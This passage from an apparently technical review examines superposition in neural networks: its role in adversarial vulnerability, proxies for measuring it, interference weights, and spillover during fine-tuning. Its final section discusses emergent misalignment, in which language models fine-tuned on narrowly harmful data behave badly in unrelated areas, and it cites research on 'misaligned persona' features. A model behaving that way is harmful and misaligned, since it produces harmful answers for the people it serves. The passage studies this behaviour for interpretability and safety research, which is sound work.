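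Overlap could create the same weakness even when a network has enough dimensions. Suppose three classes have three dimensions, but the directions of the first two have a dot product of 0.5. If their totals are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the third class should win. A network that reads each class along its own direction gives the first a score of 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, so it chooses the first instead. Stevinson and colleagues' networks did not have this overlap when they had enough dimensions. Forcing some classes to overlap in such networks would show how much of the vulnerability comes from overlap alone.

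Attacks also transferred between networks trained from different random starts. The success rate rose from 5% with independent inputs to 98% when correlations in the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Transfer doesn't distinguish the two kinds of code either, because two networks with the same arrangement share their best attacks even if that arrangement is orthogonal.

### Attacks on image classifiers

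Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they excluded the original class and the one the attack produced. Across the remaining classes, they correlated the actual change in each score with the change predicted from the overlaps.

| Width of the narrow layer, divided by the number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
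|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The correlation rises as the layer narrows, as the theory predicts, but some of the rise may have a simpler cause. The scores are dot products with the narrow layer's activations, so any attack that moves those activations straight from one class towards another changes the remaining scores by the predicted amounts. An attack has much less room to move the activations in other directions when the layer has two dimensions than when it has ten.

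Classes can also overlap because they look alike, as cats and dogs do. In another experiment, the group trained transformers of width 384, with no narrow layer, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that the activations mainly used. The correlation was 0.40 when the activations mainly used about ten dimensions and 0.68 when they mainly used about nine. Nine dimensions are enough to set all the differences between ten scores independently, so the predicted pattern can appear without a shortage of dimensions.

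Widening the narrow layer hardly changed the networks' vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 58% to 89%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. But it also suggests that crowding among the class directions wasn't the main cause, because providing enough dimensions for all ten classes left the networks about as easy to fool. Earlier layers may be responsible, but nobody has a list of their features. The group concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

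### Two proxies that disagree

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The number of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability to attack, and adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced both. Vulnerability to gradient attacks also dropped when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, so the number of features per dimension wasn't the only factor.

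Gorton and Lewis needed a substitute for counting features in the image network ResNet18, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and said they had no other hypothesis for the lower error.

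Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different proxy. They calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs, then the effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F equals n when n latents have equal shares, and is less than n when a few of them dominate. They treat a layer as using superposition if F exceeds the layer's width.

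By this measure, adversarial training can increase or decrease superposition. In small image networks, it raised F by up to 100% on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain effective features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell in early layers and rose in later ones.

The two proxies can give opposite results even for a layer with no superposition. A layer of 1,000 neurons could give each feature its own neuron, so that no feature directions overlap. It might at first use 100 features, with 20 active on each input, and later use 1,000, with one active at a time. A sparse autoencoder limited to eight active latents would reconstruct the first code poorly and the second perfectly, so Gorton and Lewis's proxy would indicate that superposition had fallen. F would rise from 100 to 1,000, so Bereska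 and colleagues' proxy would indicate that it had increased.

F also depends on the dictionary. In Thorpe's semi-local code, the dictionary with one latent for each of the sixteen objects gives F = 16 on eight neurons, again without overlap. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings, which partly avoids this problem, but the example with 1,000 neurons shows that identical settings aren't enough. A useful control would be to run both proxies on trained networks with known orthogonal features, varying how many are active at once.

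Gorton and Lewis also found that attacks activate more latents. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average number of active latents rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under a weaker, one-step attack. They expected an increase if attacks exploit interference. But a dictionary trained on clean images may activate extra latents for any unusual image, so the comparison should include random changes that disturb the activations as much as the attacks do.

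### Connections that serve no purpose

Overlap also affects the connections between layers. In the toy autoencoder, the effective connection from input feature i to output feature j is wᵢ·wⱼ. Copying the input only requires connecting each feature to itself, so a network with 100 features has 100 useful connections out of 10,000. If the network stores all 100 features as unit vectors in 20 dimensions, the other 9,900 connections have a typical strength of at least 0.2.

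Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. One practical definition they give is that a connection is interference if removing it would lower the network's loss or leave it unchanged. Such connections make it harder to work out what a network does from its weights, because they can suggest relationships that aren't useful to the network.

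They compared a toy network of this size with the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. The histogram of the toy network's connections resembled a histogram of how strongly the language model's latent for Hebrew text favoured each output token. When they trained a second toy network from a different random start, the useful connections were strong in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. Pairs of language models had shown a similar pattern.

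The toy network matches the language model only loosely, and the authors stopped training it early because this made the two look more alike. It also failed to reproduce a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) whose useful connections and apparent interference overlapped in strength. A more complicated toy network did reproduce this overlap, but not when trained to convergence. The authors state "low confidence throughout" and compare the note to a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting.

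An ordinary distributed code could produce similar histograms, because noise left over from the random starting weights would also cluster around zero and differ between training runs. Shared features can create useless connections too. In Thorpe's semi-local code, what a network learns about red circles carries over to red squares even when that doesn't help.

Another of the note's experiments used two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occurred together. Connections between the sets varied more in strength than those within each set, and some were strongly negative. Interference could explain this, because it does no harm between features that never occur together. Leftover noise shouldn't depend on which features occur together, and shared features should mostly connect related things. As a control, sorting a language model's useless connections by how often their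 features occur together would therefore help separate these explanations.

### A harmful connection in a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson measured the harm directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a width of 256, and described its MLP layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then calculated about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

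In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to the output instead raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The connection persists because other parts of the model usually outweigh it, and its effect on the output is about a thousandth that of the most influential connections from "IN".

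Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33. The most influential connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

This is better evidence than a histogram, because the loss shows that the connection is harmful. Turner and colleagues argue that training would not make it large if each connection could be set separately, so the narrow layer probably forces compromises. But those compromises don't have to come from thousands of independent features. "IN" might share a finer feature with other word fragments. If that feature correctly favours noun endings such as "utions" after most of them, the error after "IN" would be a side effect of composition.

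The authors partly share this concern. About half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, which would mean the model has far more helpful connections than its 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that a better description would need fewer, for example by splitting tokens into properties such as language and part of speech. So the number of helpful connections, like the number of latents, depends on how the model is described.

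Training wider versions of the model on the same text would be a good control. Interference between unrelated features should shrink as the width grows, whereas the side effects of a shared feature should remain as long as the model benefits from using it. The training would also have to run longer, because the loss was still falling when it stopped, and more training may have removed some of the harmful connections.

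### Spillover in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further, usually on a narrow set of examples. If fine-tuning strengthens one feature, interference also changes the readings of overlapping features, even if no training example involved them.

Spillover of this kind could explain emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. For instance, the direction for one kind of harmful answer might overlap with the directions for others. But features can overlap even when the model has enough dimensions to keep them separate. Overlap also doesn't guarantee spillover, because a later layer can read one feature along a direction perpendicular to the other's.

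Several studies point towards a shared feature instead. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) compared sparse autoencoder latents before and after fine-tuning. They found several latents for "misaligned personas". One of these, for a toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and predicted which models would show it. If many kinds of harmful answer depend on one persona, strengthening it would affect them all, even if the model's features were orthogonal.

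*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn to confine its misbehavior to the narrow area, but only with an extra term in the training loss. General misalignment achieved a lower loss and was more robust to disturbances. It is therefore the easier solution to learn, which explains the broad effect without invoking crowding.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changes the weights in similar directions. We would expect this whether the tasks strengthen one shared feature or several overlapping ones. Filtering the training data wouldn't distinguish these explanations either, because removing the examples that most activate a harmful direction should reduce misbehaviour whether that direction represents a shared persona or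 overlaps with separate harmful features.

A better test would use pairs of features with the same overlap, some related in meaning and some not. If superposition is responsible, strengthening one feature should affect unrelated partners as much as related ones, including harmless ones, whereas a shared persona should mainly affect related behaviour. The researchers would need to estimate the feature directions without using the dictionary, because absorption can make latents overlap when the features don't.

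| Test | Small linear classifier | Image classifiers | Weights in a one-layer transformer | Spillover in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent feature list | pass: the researchers generated the classes' totals | partly: the labels are a fixed list, but each image has one label | partly: the vocabulary is a fixed list, but the latents come from the activations | fail: the persona features come from a dictionary |
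| Overlap | pass | pass for the class directions | pass for tokens, but certain in advance | not measured between separate features |
| Joint recovery | not shown: the network only has to pick the largest total | not shown: one class wins | not tested | not tested |
| Count above width | pass only if winning is enough | pass only in the narrowest layers, and only if winning is enough | pass only if tokens are features | not tested |
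| Predicted dependence on sparsity and width | pass for width: crowded classes are easier to attack | mixed: the pattern of attacks depends on width, but accuracy under attack hardly does | not tested: one width | not tested |
| Use by the network | pass, but easily: the class scores are the output | pass, but easily: the class scores are the output | pass: removing connections changes the loss | pass for the toxic persona, which controls behaviour |
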